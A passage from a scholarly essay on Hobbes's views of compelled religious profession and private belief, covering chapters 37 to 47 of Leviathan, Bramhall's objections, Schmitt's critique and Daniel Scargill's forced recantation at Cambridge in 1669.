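Hobbes could hold both views by separating a pastor's appointment from his work. A king may appoint and dismiss a physician, but he cannot make poisoning patients part of medicine. Likewise, the sovereign decides who may preach, but Christ's commission settles what preaching is for. This limits the sovereign more than Hobbes usually allows, since he also lets the sovereign judge which doctrines pastors may teach. But the limit is narrow, because a pastor could accept his king's opinion on every disputed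 question and still refuse to honour an idol.

Another difficulty is that every pastor was a subject first, and Hobbes holds that an earlier covenant cancels a later one that conflicts with it. The pastor's promise therefore cannot release him from obeying the king. He also needs a command from God, and Hobbes must say that a pastor can know he has received one. Dismissal does not completely solve the problem either, because if a king removed the pastor from office and then ordered him to bow as a layman, his former congregation would still look to him as a guide.

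Thomas Cranmer, whom Henry VIII had made archbishop of Canterbury, faced something like this. He believed that the king was head of the English church, but Mary I restored the pope's authority and imprisoned him. In one of his submissions in 1556 he said he was content to obey the king and queen's laws because they had accepted the pope with Parliament's consent. He then signed much fuller recantations, withdrew them on the day of his execution, and put the hand that had signed them into the fire first. If his charge as archbishop was purely civil, that submission was correct. It looks more like desertion by the standard of chapter 45, at least if the Roman worship he accepted was idolatrous.

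### Shadrach, Meshach and Abednego

In Daniel 3, King Nebuchadnezzar of Babylon sets up a golden image and orders his officials to fall down before it when the music plays, or burn in a furnace. Three Jewish officials refuse. They tell him that their God can rescue them, but that even if he does not, they will not serve the king's gods. The king has them thrown into the fire, but they come out unharmed, and he promotes them.

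Hobbes does not mention them in chapter 45. Bramhall cited them against him, along with Daniel, who was thrown to the lions for praying to God against a royal decree. Bramhall asked sarcastically how much wiser Hobbes was than these men. Hobbes replied that they were "worthy Champions of the true Religion", but that "God requireth not of every man to be a Champion".

By Hobbes's rules, Shadrach, Meshach and Abednego could have bowed. They were administrators and had no commission to preach. According to the Bible, the king had found them ten times wiser than his magicians, so others may well have taken them as a guide. But a herald had announced the penalty to the whole crowd, so their fear would have been as evident as their worship. Hobbes also could not easily call the bow rebellion against God as king of the Jews, since he says in chapter 40 that during the Captivity the Jews "had no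 Commonwealth at all".

The three men, however, told the king that they would neither serve his gods nor worship the image, and they made no exception for bowing without inward worship. Hobbes can say that they chose the better course without being obliged to, and the story is consistent with this, since it does not say what other Jews did or condemn anyone who bowed. But under the test of eternal death their refusal would be unjust, yet he called them worthy.

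## The priest's miracle and the search into private belief

In chapter 37 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes imagines a man who says certain words over a piece of bread and claims that God has turned it into a god, a man, or both, although it still looks like bread. Hobbes plainly has the Catholic mass in mind. The subject's first question is whether a miracle has happened, and Hobbes wants to settle who may answer it.

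Hobbes defines a miracle as a work of God, outside the ordinary course of nature, that shows the elect that God has sent someone to save them. A priest who claims a miracle is therefore also claiming authority. Hobbes thinks miracles are easy to fake. If one man pretends to be lame and another pretends to cure him, they will deceive many people, and if others join the plot as witnesses, they will deceive many more. Like David Hume a century later, Hobbes questions the evidence for miracles, but the philosopher Edwin Curley points out in *Hobbes and the Cause of Religious Toleration* that Hobbes does not deny that they occur.

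Hobbes says that people who see the bread have no reason to believe the priest, or to fear him, until they have asked the sovereign, who is God's lieutenant. If the sovereign says that nothing has happened, the priest has spoken presumptuously. If the sovereign says that the bread has changed, subjects must not contradict him. Hobbes calls the sovereign's judgment public reason and a subject's own judgment private reason. He argues that subjects made the sovereign the judge of such questions when they gave him the power to do whatever their peace requires.

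But "thought is free", so a private man may believe or disbelieve the miracle in his heart. Hobbes suggests that he decide by asking what those who claim or "countenance" the miracle would gain if others believed it. A sovereign who certifies a miracle countenances it, so by this advice a subject may suspect his own ruler of fraud, provided he keeps the suspicion to himself.

### Silence, profession and belief

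A sovereign who accepts the miracle might order a doubter to keep quiet, to say that the bread is Christ's body, or to believe it. Hobbes clearly allows the order to keep quiet. Jolley is more cautious about the order to speak. He takes submission to mean not challenging the sovereign's ruling and, if it means anything more, being willing to proclaim the ruling in public. But Hobbes settles the question at the end of the passage, where he says that private reason must submit to public reason when it comes to confessing the faith, which leaves only belief beyond the sovereign's command.

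Silence compromises the doubter less than professing the doctrine, which requires him to say something he believes is false. If he says nothing, his neighbours can only guess what he thinks. He may not be able to stay silent at a church service, though, because the congregation has to make the responses.

Jolley asks whether Hobbes is entitled to speak of a liberty to believe, since Hobbes defines liberty as the absence of obstacles to motion and nobody can simply decide what to believe. Jolley answers that beliefs are free in Hobbes's sense because torture and threats cannot redirect them. On this reading, "thought is free" describes how minds work, and the sovereign does not grant this freedom and cannot withdraw it.

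Suppose the sovereign wrongly rules that the bread is Christ's body. By the rules on idolatry in chapter 45, a subject who trusts the ruling and sincerely adores the bread commits idolatry, but a sceptic who kneels because he fears the law does not. The subject whose private reason follows public reason is then worse off than the one who thinks the ruling absurd. Hobbes would probably answer with Paul's image of the builders, but that image concerns false doctrine, so he would have to extend it to false worship.

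### Authorized and true

Bramhall made a similar objection about prophets to the one he made about two sovereigns who interpret Scripture differently. He said that, by Hobbes's principles, a man who teaches transubstantiation is a true prophet in France and a false one in England. Hobbes answered that he had "never said that Princes can make Doctrines or Prophecies true or false", and had said only that they may forbid people to teach a doctrine in public, whether it is true or false.

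The same answer applies to the priest's bread. The sovereign's ruling ends the public argument but doesn't change what the bread is. Similarly, a jury's verdict settles whether a defendant goes to prison, even if the jurors are mistaken about what he did.

Bramhall made a stronger point, which Hobbes did not answer. He quoted Hobbes as saying that the word of the interpreter of Scripture "is the word of God". If that were literally true, two conflicting interpretations would both be God's word, and presumably both true. Hobbes has to mean that subjects must obey the interpreter as they would obey God, not that the interpretation is true.

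Hobbes also says that if one of the two readings is necessary to salvation, those who hold the other will be damned. If neither is, the disagreement does no harm, except that the two sides may call each other atheists "and fight about it". The bread is not part of the one article necessary to salvation, so the dispute about it does not put anyone's salvation at risk. But he admits that a sovereign can authorize a fatal error, and that the sovereign's authority would not save a subject who believed it.

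Jolley's comparison with a client who authorizes a legal brief without believing it best fits the demand for silence. The attorney speaks, and the client only has to refrain from disowning her. A subject who must recite that the bread is Christ's body is more like a client who has to repeat the brief as a witness, which an honest client could not do if he thought it false. Hobbes would reply that a recital on command is not testimony, because everyone knows that the law requires it.

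### Examination and inquisition

Hobbes says in chapter 42 that inward faith is "in its own nature invisible" and therefore exempt from all human jurisdiction. The words and actions that come from it are not exempt, because they can breach a subject's civil obedience. So nobody can accuse a doubter of anything until he says or does something.

A ruler might still try to make him reveal his opinion. In chapter 46 Hobbes condemns attempts to extend the law to people's thoughts "by examination, and inquisition of what they hold" even when their speech and actions conform. Those examined either suffer for telling the truth or lie out of fear. English readers would have remembered the Court of High Commission, a church court that could make suspects swear to answer its questions before they knew the charges. Parliament abolished it in 1641.

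Hobbes allows one kind of questioning. Before the sovereign employs someone as a teacher, he may ask whether the man is content to preach certain doctrines. If the man says no, the only consequence is that the sovereign may refuse him the post. The question is about what the man will teach, so he could truthfully say yes while privately doubting the doctrines.

Hobbes lets a sovereign order people to recite a creed but not ask them whether they believe it. The best explanation is that an examiner wants to know what is in the subject's mind, so a false answer deceives him. A man who recites a creed because the law requires it deceives nobody, at least while people remember the law. The distinction would no longer hold if a law ordered everyone to recite that they inwardly believed the creed.

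Hobbes went further in his reply to Bramhall, where he blamed the heathen princes "for compelling men to speak what they thought not" and did not absolve Christian rulers of the same fault. He added that since the first four general councils, church authorities had burned and killed more Christians for religion alone than the heathen emperors had. His criticism covers forced professions as well as interrogations, so a ruler who forces a false profession does wrong, although the subject must still obey him.

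### Whether the limit is a right

In chapter 40 Hobbes again places belief outside the law because only God knows the heart and nobody believes at will. These claims of fact explain why a command to believe would be pointless, but they do not oblige a ruler to stop asking people what they believe.

In chapter 46 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that to force a man to accuse himself of opinions, when the law does not forbid his actions, "is against the law of nature". A sovereign who runs an inquisition therefore sins against God, as David did in killing Uriah, but he does his subjects no injustice.

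Jolley interprets a similar "ought" in chapter 47 as prudent advice to rulers. Hobbes does give such advice, as when a speaker in *Behemoth* says that suppressing a doctrine "does but unite and exasperate" those who already believe it. Curley thinks this may exaggerate the limits of state power, because the Spanish and Portuguese Inquisitions seem to have been quite effective in keeping the Reformation out. If Hobbes were only giving advice, a ruler with effective inquisitors could ignore it.

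Hobbes's condemnation in chapter 46 is stricter than that. It belongs with the duty he gives rulers in the *Elements*, to forbid nothing that the law of nature allows unless the good of the commonwealth requires it. A ruler owes this duty to God, even when he could safely break it. But the duty has a gap, because the ruler himself decides what the good of the commonwealth requires.

Subjects have one small right here, the liberty not to confess a crime without assurance of pardon, which Hobbes lists among the true liberties in chapter 21. If a law made it a crime to doubt the miracle, a doubter under questioning could refuse to answer without injustice. He would have this liberty because confessing would endanger him, whether the crime was heresy or theft. The liberty would not stop the sovereign from punishing him for his silence or excuse him from reciting the creed.

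### If rulers could read thoughts

Part of Hobbes's argument depends on thoughts being hidden. If a sovereign could see what each subject believed, he would know who doubted the miracle without questioning anyone, and the complaint about forced self-accusation would no longer apply.

The claim that belief is involuntary would still hold. No law could oblige a subject to believe in the miracle, so doubting it would break no law. Hobbes says in chapter 28 that punishment is for breaking the law, and that punishing an innocent subject is against the law of nature. A sovereign who killed a silent doubter would be treating him as an enemy, and the doubter could defend himself.

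If rulers could see into people's minds, intentions would lose more of their protection than beliefs. Hobbes says in chapter 27 that a man who intends to steal or kill sins even if he never acts, but that there is "no place for human accusation" when an intention does not show itself outwardly. That reason for not punishing intentions would disappear. The sovereign could then make planning to rebel a crime, because people can be obliged not to form such a plan in a way that they cannot be obliged to believe that bread has become flesh.

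He could also use what he learned without punishing anyone, for example by keeping doubters out of schools and pulpits or having officials watch them. Hobbes's theory would permit this, though it would leave doubters with little beyond their private beliefs.

### Independent congregations in chapter 47

Near the end of *Leviathan*, Hobbes seems to offer believers much more than freedom of private thought. He describes how the clergy tied three "knots" on the liberty of the early Christians. The presbyters, who led the first congregations, agreed on a common doctrine and excommunicated people who rejected it. Later the presbyters of the chief cities made themselves bishops over the others, and finally the bishop of Rome took authority over them all.

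England had untied the knots in reverse order. Elizabeth ended the pope's power, the Presbyterians put down the bishops, and then the Presbyterians lost power too. Hobbes says this has brought the English back to "the independency of the primitive Christians", who followed Paul, Cephas or Apollos as each liked best. He calls this "perhaps the best", as long as there is no contention and people do not measure Christ's doctrine by their affection for the minister. Readers in 1651 would have thought of the Independents, Puritans who wanted each congregation to choose its own minister and were then powerful in Parliament. In 1650 Parliament had repealed the penalties for staying away from church.

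Hobbes gives two reasons. First, nothing ought to have power over people's consciences except the Word itself, which produces faith as God chooses and not always as preachers intend. Second, teachers who see danger in every little error cannot reasonably ask a man to follow someone else's reason or a majority vote, which is hardly better than staking his salvation on a coin toss.

Jolley thinks the second reason is aimed at the clergy's assumptions, since Hobbes himself believes that few errors are dangerous. Chapter 46 supports him. There Hobbes says that forcing people to reveal their opinions is especially wrong in those who teach that a false opinion leads to eternal torment, because anyone who believed this would rather trust his own judgment than that of someone who would not suffer for the mistake.

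The Latin edition of 1668 leaves out the praise of independency. Curley suggests that after the Restoration the praise looked too much like support for Oliver Cromwell, the Independents' most powerful ally. Jolley says that challenging the restored bishops had become politically unwise. Teresa Bejan, in *Difference without Disagreement*, argues that Hobbes had by then given up hope that independent congregations could live in peace. Hobbes would have cut the passage for any of these reasons, so the omission does not show which explanation is right.

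Hobbes also added a dialogue as an appendix to the Latin edition. In one passage, a speaker says that Christians are not bound by what the Fathers of the Council of Nicaea asserted beyond Scripture, and that each should seek his own salvation in Scripture at his own "very great risk". In another, a speaker uses Christ's parable of the weeds among the wheat to argue that God should punish heretics at the last judgment. Hobbes also argues that English law has had no basis for prosecuting heresy since the High Commission ended. When he wrote the appendix, Parliament was considering a bill against atheism that threatened him personally.

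The appendix is less tolerant in places. It explains that Constantine and other Roman emperors punished heretics to stop Christians, especially soldiers, from splitting into factions and killing one another. Curley judges the Latin edition more favourable to toleration overall than the English one. He is right about individuals with unorthodox opinions, but the Latin edition no longer recommends letting people choose their own ministers.

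### The dispute over Hobbes's tolerance

Some readers have doubted that Hobbes meant the praise. The Earl of Clarendon, a former friend, said Hobbes wrote it because people thought Cromwell was an Independent. The historian Noel Malcolm thinks it looks like a last-minute change to suit the new rulers. The manuscript of *Leviathan* that Hobbes presented to the future Charles II gives these doubts some support. According to Bejan, Hobbes blames the Presbyterians and Independents there for teaching the people that sovereignty could be divided, but he does not name the Independents in the printed book, evidently to avoid offending them.

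Bejan nevertheless thinks he was sincere. She points to the conclusion of *Leviathan*, a few pages later, where Hobbes considers the claim that people with contrary opinions cannot live in lasting friendship. He answers that such friendship is difficult but not impossible, and that "education, and discipline" sometimes achieve it. This is the same guarded hope as in "perhaps the best", and Hobbes had no party to please there.

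Scholars who accept the praise as sincere disagree about how much toleration it allows. Richard Tuck calls *Leviathan* a defence of toleration and the passage its most passionate statement. Curley thinks Tuck goes too far, because Hobbes so often says the sovereign must control what people say and do. Jeffrey Collins connects Hobbes with the Independents who wanted the state to support and supervise the congregations, and Jolley adopts Collins's view that Hobbes was offering rulers prudent advice. Arash Abizadeh replies to Collins that Hobbes praised the Independents' tolerance, not their support for state control. He argues that one official public worship could exist alongside dissenting worship in private.

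Bejan asks what Hobbes's two conditions would require, and concludes that he would let people differ in religion only if they kept quiet about it. The sovereign would license preachers, and nobody would try to convert anyone else. Hobbes writes in *De Cive* that "the mere act of disagreement is offensive", because disagreeing with a man implies that he is wrong. In chapter 27 of *Leviathan*, he says that a man who comes from the Indies to persuade the English to accept a new religion may justly be punished, partly because he does what he would not approve in someone else.

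This interpretation fits chapter 37 better than the others, since the man who doubts the miracle may also think as he likes if he does not contradict the sovereign. But Bejan herself points out that if the state trains and approves every minister, they will all teach much the same thing, and nobody will have much reason to prefer Paul to Apollos. She thinks Hobbes had given up the idea by the time he wrote *Behemoth*, where a speaker asks whether it would have been better to kill the seditious preachers, perhaps a thousand of them, before they preached, since the war killed a hundred thousand.

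Hobbes did think in 1651 that a state could let people choose their own ministers, which goes well beyond freedom of thought because church attendance is public. But this gives a subject no claim against his sovereign. When Parliament restored compulsory Anglican worship in the 1660s, a member of an independent congregation could complain that the policy was foolish or even sinful, but in Hobbes's view he still had to obey.

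### Schmitt's objection

Many of these scholars ask whether Hobbes allowed enough freedom, but the German jurist Carl Schmitt, who had joined the Nazi Party in 1933, complained that Hobbes allowed too much. In *The Leviathan in the State Theory of Thomas Hobbes* (1938), Schmitt argued that the sovereign is at his most powerful in the passage about miracles, because he decides what counts as one. Yet in the same passage Hobbes leaves the subject his private judgment, which Schmitt called the seed of death in Hobbes's state.

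Part of Schmitt's argument is historical. He says that a state that asks only for outward conformity leaves its subjects to think that what is inside them matters most. In his account, Spinoza then reversed Hobbes's priorities, putting freedom of thought first and making public peace a limit on it. Later, churches, parties and other associations used the freedom of the private sphere to take over the state. Schmitt blamed Jewish thinkers, beginning with Spinoza, for exploiting Hobbes's mistake. This antisemitic story leaves out the Christians who argued for liberty of conscience independently of Hobbes. Roger Williams, a radical Independent, published *The Bloudy Tenent of Persecution* in 1644, seven years before *Leviathan*.

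Spinoza also needed more than the freedom of thought that Hobbes had allowed. In the *Theological-Political Treatise* (1670) he defends the freedom to say what one thinks, and argues that even the wisest people cannot keep quiet. If he is right, private disbelief will not stay private, and Schmitt has found a real weakness. But Hobbes's sovereign is allowed to punish people for what they say. The weakness would then be that he cannot enforce silence, and he would have the same trouble even if Hobbes had never said that thought was free.

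Schmitt also writes as though Hobbes could have let the sovereign demand belief, but a sovereign who did so would only get the same outward conformity and more lies. Hobbes's state is not indifferent to what people think, since it controls the schools and pulpits. Curley's example of the Inquisitions does not help Schmitt much, because they relied on denunciations, confessions and observed conduct, and Hobbes's sovereign can already punish forbidden words and acts.

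Schmitt's argument is stronger if he means that a state is weak when its subjects obey without believing in it. Hobbes agrees, and says in *Behemoth* that the power of the mighty has "no foundation but in the opinion and belief of the people". A few people who doubt that the bread has changed are no danger to the sovereign. But if most of his subjects followed Hobbes's advice, asked who gained from the miracle and concluded that the sovereign did, they might also begin to doubt his right to rule, and he could not end their doubts by command.

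## Daniel Scargill's forced recantation, 1669

In July 1669 the University of Cambridge made a young man named Daniel Scargill tell a full church that he no longer agreed with Hobbes. But Hobbes held that a subject should profess such things on command whether or not they are true, so the congregation had reason to wonder whether Scargill meant it.

### From fellowship to expulsion

Scargill entered Corpus Christi College in 1662, aged fifteen, as a poorer student who paid his way by serving richer ones. The college elected him a fellow in 1667. His tutor, Thomas Tenison, who later became archbishop of Canterbury, and the college's new master, John Spencer, were both keen on the new science. Parkin (1999), in *Hobbism in the Later 1660s*, reconstructs what happened next from manuscripts that James Axtell had discussed in a 1965 article. Most of the testimony comes from Scargill's opponents.

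In the autumn of 1668 Scargill argued in a public disputation that the origin of the world could be explained mechanically, and that the system of the universe does not prove that God exists. Students defended provocative theses in these exercises, so this alone did not show what he believed. But he also told Tenison privately that the soul was "but a trembling atome". After his colleagues warned him, he promised not to offend again, but he then defended the thesis that moral justice rests on civil law, and sent to the college for a book against Hobbes to help him prepare.

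That December he appeared before the university's consistory court, made up of heads of colleges. When Peter Gunning, a professor of divinity, pointed out that some of his theses differed from Hobbes's views, Scargill answered that in those places "Mr Hobbs canted". Parkin infers that Scargill took what he wanted from Hobbes and combined it with the atomism of Epicurus. The court demanded a public recantation, which he apparently made, and suspended him until June.

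During the suspension some of the fellows collected stories about his private life. They said he began the day with a pint of sack, kept gaming tables in his rooms and started a street quarrel at King's Lynn in which men drew swords. The court expelled him on 12 March 1669. Parkin calls the fellows' efforts a smear campaign and thinks Spencer was protecting himself, since he was about to publish a daring book on Jewish divination and could not risk sheltering a known Hobbist.

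Scargill went to London and found help at the royal court, though nobody knows from whom. Two months after the expulsion, letters arrived from the king ordering the university to restore him. They suggested that he recant again and declare his future adherence to the doctrine and discipline of the Church of England. The university delayed until the archbishop of Canterbury, Gilbert Sheldon, wrote urging Spencer to hurry. The university court then told Scargill to write a recantation. He first appeared without one, and when he did produce one, the court amended it several times. On his way to have the final version approved, he met a friend and called the recantation his "evensong", which Spencer took as a sign that he was not serious.

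### What Scargill renounced

Scargill delivered the text in Great St Mary's church on 25 July, and it appeared in print soon afterwards. Scargill, in *The Recantation of Daniel Scargill* (1669), blames the devil and his own conceit, confesses to swearing and drunkenness, and renounces five positions:

1. All right of dominion is founded only in power.
2. All moral righteousness is founded only in the civil magistrate's law.
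3. Only civil authority makes the Scriptures law.
4. Subjects must obey whatever the magistrate commands, even against divine moral laws.
5. There is glory in being an atheist and in having the reputation of one.

The list of charges at the beginning is more lurid, and includes the claims that people ought to obey the devil if he were omnipotent and that they should obey a magistrate who commands theft, murder and adultery. Parkin found no evidence outside the *Recantation* that Scargill had said these things. The theses about the origin of the world and the soul no longer appear, so the Hobbism that he renounced is almost entirely a doctrine about power.

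These positions are not quite Hobbes's doctrine. Hobbes derived God's natural right to rule from his irresistible power, and thought that most of Scripture becomes law only when the sovereign makes it so. But he also held that the laws of nature are valid before any state exists, and that subjects need the sovereign mainly to turn them into definite legal duties. The fourth position leaves out the test of eternal death. The fifth has nothing to do with Hobbes, who always denied being an atheist.

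### Why nobody could believe him

Near the end, Scargill says he does not want anyone to mistake his confession for "an act of civil obedience or submission in me". He means an act in keeping with his former principles, in which he said what his superiors ordered while thinking otherwise. He calls God to witness that he loathes such conduct as "the basest and most damnable hypocrisie", worse than the secret reservations that people accused the Jesuits of allowing. He then says he recants freely, "not in compliance with the command or will of any other", and not for worldly advantage.

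This last claim is very hard to believe, because the court had ordered him to write the text and he was trying to recover his fellowship. A man can be glad to do what he is told, but Scargill said that neither the order nor the reward had influenced him.

Parkin supposes somebody on the court remembered what Hobbes had said about profession and made Scargill add the passage. In his later article *Baiting the Bear*, he says that Scargill undermined the recantation by drawing attention to the problem. Springborg, in *Hobbes on religion*, similarly thinks that Scargill was pointing it out to his accusers. Any of these may be right, since the draft passed through several hands. But the heads of colleges approved the final text, so they presumably thought the passage would help.

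Swearing that he was not merely obeying could not make Scargill's recantation more convincing, as an example with invented numbers shows. Suppose a listener is 80 per cent sure that Scargill is still a Hobbist, and imagine a hundred men in his position, of whom eighty are still Hobbists and twenty have honestly changed their minds. If the court orders them all to recant, they all will, the converts because they mean it and the Hobbists because they have been told to. Eighty of the hundred recantations come from Hobbists, so the listener should still be 80 per cent sure. If the court then orders the men to swear that they are not merely obeying, all hundred will swear it, and the listener should be no less sure than before.

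A recantation is evidence of conversion only if some of the unconverted would refuse to make it. If half of the eighty Hobbists refused, forty would recant along with the twenty converts, and the listener's confidence that a man who recanted was still a Hobbist would fall from 80 to about 67 per cent. But a Hobbist who refused would be ignoring Hobbes's advice, so, oddly, Scargill could have shown that he did not follow Hobbes on this point by refusing to renounce him.

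The joke about evensong was better evidence than the sermon because a Hobbist was more likely than a convert to make it. If 30 per cent of the 80 Hobbists and 10 per cent of the 20 converts would make such a joke, 24 of the 26 jokers would be Hobbists. The listener's confidence that the speaker was a Hobbist should then rise from 80 to about 92 per cent. These figures are also made up, but Spencer was reasoning along similar lines.

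Parkin says that the added passage destabilises the whole text. Readers of chapter 42 of *Leviathan* already had reason to doubt the recantation, and the passage gave everyone else a reason too. People who were not Hobbists also lied to keep their posts, but a man who feared that God would punish a false oath had a reason not to swear one, so his oath was some evidence of what he believed. A Hobbist who thought that commanded words belonged to the commander lacked that reason. The court also went beyond what Hobbes thought a ruler should ask by demanding a statement about Scargill's inward thoughts.

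The fellows of Corpus refused to take him back. They quoted his own passage about outward obedience as a reason for not believing him, and complained that he was now infamous throughout the university "if not the whole nation". Scargill never recovered his fellowship. He later became a clergyman and was rector of Mulbarton in Norfolk. Either a sincere convert or a Hobbist content to conform to the king's church could have done the same.

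### Can anyone trust a Hobbist's promise?

Scargill also said that nobody should trust Hobbists "upon any obligation of their Faith" in any college, city or kingdom, because they could defeat all oaths and would comply with any usurper if it suited them.

J. C. makes a similar objection in the preface to Durham's sermons, where he attacks Hobbes over Naaman. He asks what security people could have in their oaths and bargains if they might "promise, and swear one thing, and resolve another in their hearts". He thinks it would be even worse to allow this where God's honour is at stake. His argument works only if the compelled denial of Christ and the dishonest promise are the same kind of act.

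A Hobbesian can answer that a forced recantation differs from a borrower's promise to repay a loan. Hobbes's permission to say what one does not believe covers statements that the sovereign orders. Nobody orders the borrower to make his promise, and once he has made it, both the law of nature and the sovereign's law require him to repay.

The lender does not have to rely on the borrower's sincerity anyway. Hobbes says in chapter 14 that without a common power, reasonable suspicion voids a covenant that depends on trust. Under a sovereign, the covenant stands because a court can enforce it.

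The best part of the reply concerns what a person can do after he has spoken. A promise gives the lender a claim on a man's future conduct, which he controls, so he can still pay ten pounds that he promised without meaning to pay. A creed reports a state of mind, and a man who recites one he doubts cannot make himself believe it. Hobbes also treats compulsion differently in the two cases. He excuses a Christian who denies Christ out of fear, but he thinks that a man who promises money to a thief to save his life must pay unless the civil law releases him.

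The university could therefore have got something useful from Scargill, even if he was still a Hobbist, by making him promise not to teach Hobbism again. In his letters, the king had asked for something close to this, that Scargill declare his future adherence to the Church of England. The printed recantation never mentions the Church of England and is mostly about the state of Scargill's heart.

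The fellows might not have trusted a promise either. Scargill had broken the one he made to his colleagues in 1668. As a new fellow he had also sworn not to sue the master for his place if the college ejected him for a notorious scandal, and after his expulsion he used his father as an intermediary to get around the oath. Hobbes would have had to condemn the broken promise and probably the evasion. The fellows had good grounds for distrusting Scargill even if they had never read *Leviathan*.

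The reply works well against J. C., because Hobbes permits nobody to make a promise he doesn't mean to keep. It is weaker for promises that no court can check. In chapter 15 Hobbes imagines a "Foole" who says it is reasonable to break a covenant whenever it pays. Hobbes answers that people who learn of this opinion will not accept him into their society, except by mistake. Parkin objects in *Thomas Hobbes and the Problem of Self-Censorship* that this does not deal with a fool who keeps his opinion to himself. Hobbes also argues that a man who relies on other people's mistakes is risking his life, but that is a weak deterrent when the stakes are small and he is unlikely to get caught.

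Parkin also goes too far in saying that Hobbes's laws of nature don't apply to a person's inner intentions. Hobbes says in chapter 15 that these laws bind the conscience, and that a man can break one even by an act that agrees with it, if he thinks the act is contrary to it. The silent fool therefore does wrong by Hobbes's standards as soon as he plans to cheat, though Hobbes can offer him little reason to care.

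Richard Allestree, an Oxford professor of divinity, had pressed this point in a sermon before the king in November 1667. He asked why a man without religion or virtue should keep his covenants if he "can safely break them". Hobbes agreed that the fear of God helps people keep their word, and he thought the whole purpose of an oath was to invoke that fear. But he held that an oath adds nothing to the obligation, and his account of hell made God's punishments less frightening. Many Christians have cheated despite fearing hell, so Allestree may have overestimated how much difference that fear makes.

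Scargill's remark about usurpers is the part of the objection that Hobbes can't fully answer. In *Leviathan* a subject's obligation lasts only as long as the sovereign can protect him. A Hobbist who swore loyalty to Charles II could therefore submit to a conqueror once Charles had lost the power to defend him. Hobbes says this openly, so it isn't deceit, but the oath would stop binding in an emergency in which a king might need it most.

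Unlike private traders, rulers also lose a way to find out what people believe. The Act of Uniformity of 1662 required clergymen to declare their "unfeigned assent and consent" to everything in the Prayer Book. A Hobbist would make this declaration whatever he believed, so the government would learn only that he was willing to obey. Hobbes could reply that a sensible ruler wants only obedience.

### What Hobbes did when he was threatened

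According to *Baiting the Bear*, Scargill's ordeal was probably much like the one Hobbes's enemies wanted for Hobbes. After the plague and the Great Fire of London, many preachers explained the disasters as God's judgment on the nation's sins, and in October 1666 the House of Commons took up a bill against atheism and profaneness. The House told the bill's committee to look into *Leviathan* and a book by the Catholic priest Thomas White. One member heard that someone had moved to burn Hobbes's book. Under the bill, a first offender would have had to pay fifty pounds and recant.

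Parkin has no doubt that Hobbes would have recanted, since his principles required it. This made him awkward to prosecute. His critics could accuse him of hiding his real opinions but could not prove it, and if they won, they would get a recantation they did not believe.

In 1667 the House of Lords considered a version of the bill that would also have punished people who denied the immortality of the soul or eternal torment in hell. In the spring of 1668 a Lords committee asked two judges whether existing law could deal with such offences. One of them mentioned the old writ for burning heretics. John Cosin, the bishop of Durham, who had attended Hobbes during a serious illness in France, asked about a heresy statute of Henry VIII's reign and learned that Parliament had repealed it. The bill eventually lapsed. Hobbes told his friend John Aubrey that he had burned some of his papers for fear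 of a search.

Hobbes kept writing, however. He seems to have begun translating *Leviathan* into Latin soon after the Commons first named it, and he published the translation in Amsterdam in 1668. His Dutch publisher promised to send plenty of copies to London booksellers. Hobbes removed or revised passages on hell that the new version of the bill would have covered, and defended his theology in the appendix. He also conceded a point about the Trinity to Cosin, who had objected to his claim that Moses represented one of the persons of God.

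In England Hobbes asked for licences and mostly did not publish when officials refused them. In June 1668 he offered to cut a passage from his history of heresy that questioned whether recent burnings had been legal, though he said he saw no reason to remove it. The government still refused, and the book appeared only after his death. Officials also refused to license *Behemoth* and his dialogue on the common law.

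Hobbes wrote a letter about Scargill's recantation and gave it to Sir John Birkenhead for a licence. Aubrey, whom Springborg quotes, says that Birkenhead refused the licence to please the bishops and would not return the letter. Hobbes had kept no copy and was sorry, because he "liked it well enough himselfe". Scargill had seen or heard enough of the letter to describe it, and according to him Hobbes threatened legal action against Cambridge. Without the letter, we cannot tell whether Hobbes thought Scargill was right to recant.

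Hobbes had other reasons besides fear for keeping quiet. In 1645, long before these threats, he asked the Earl of Newcastle to keep his paper on free will private. He thought most people would misunderstand his view that all their actions have necessary causes and would conclude that it did not matter how they behaved.

Hobbes professed to be a member of the Church of England. In 1662 he told the king that he did not maintain the unusual theology of *Leviathan*, that the book contained nothing against bishops, and that Cosin could testify to his religion. Springborg thinks the claim about bishops is false to the spirit of the book. She is surely right, since in chapter 47 Hobbes describes the end of the bishops' power as the untying of a knot. She also reports two stories about his illness in France. In one, he told Cosin that he liked the Church of England best of all. In the other, he threatened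 the clergymen around his bed that he would expose all their cheats "from Aaron to yourselves".

Hobbes therefore obeyed less than his theory required. He submitted to the licensers in London while sending his book to English readers through Amsterdam, even though the government plainly did not want them to have it. He may have told himself that no law had condemned the Latin text. But by the standard of chapter 42, a subject should not publish doctrines he knows his sovereign wants to keep from the public.

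Hobbes's disobedience makes his sincerity easier to judge than Scargill's. His concessions under threat, such as the correction about the Trinity, are weak evidence of his beliefs, because he would have made them whatever he believed. The opinions he kept expressing when it was dangerous are much better evidence. He went on insisting that God is a body, although this was one of the doctrines for which people called him an atheist. Springborg finds it hard to believe that a man so outspoken about unpopular opinions was insincere. This is persuasive about the opinions that got him into trouble, but it doesn't show that he was sincere in professing loyalty to the Church of England, which was in his interest.

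## The subject convinced that obeying will damn him

A subject who accepts Hobbes's theology can kneel wherever the law tells him to without fearing for his soul, but most of Hobbes's readers did not accept it. Suppose a king orders everyone, on pain of death, to kneel before the consecrated bread at mass, and one subject is sure that God will damn him for kneeling. He has read *Leviathan*, but he thinks Hobbes misunderstood the story of Naaman and that salvation requires much more than believing that Jesus is the Christ.

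Hobbes predicts that a subject will refuse to obey if he is convinced that obeying will damn him. He gives conflicting grounds for deciding whether the refusal is unjust, but he lets the king punish it either way.

### Whether he will obey

In chapter 42 of *Leviathan*, Hobbes says that people act on their opinions about the good or harm their actions will do them. Those who think that obeying the sovereign will hurt them more than disobeying "will disobey the laws", and so bring on civil war. He predicts this without asking whether they are right, and the prediction is his reason for giving the sovereign control of teaching.

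Hobbes opens Chapter 38 with a similar warning that no commonwealth can stand if anyone but the sovereign can give greater rewards than life or inflict greater punishments than death.

Hobbes is less consistent about how strong religious fear is. In chapter 29 he says that the fear of darkness and ghosts is greater than other fears, so a clergy that opposes the king will always find supporters. But in chapter 14, writing about oaths, he says that people commonly fear other men more than invisible spirits, although the spirits have more power. Both may be true of the same person, because execution is a more immediate threat than hell. Quintus, who gave himself up to the authorities at Smyrna and then sacrificed to the gods, probably felt each fear in turn.

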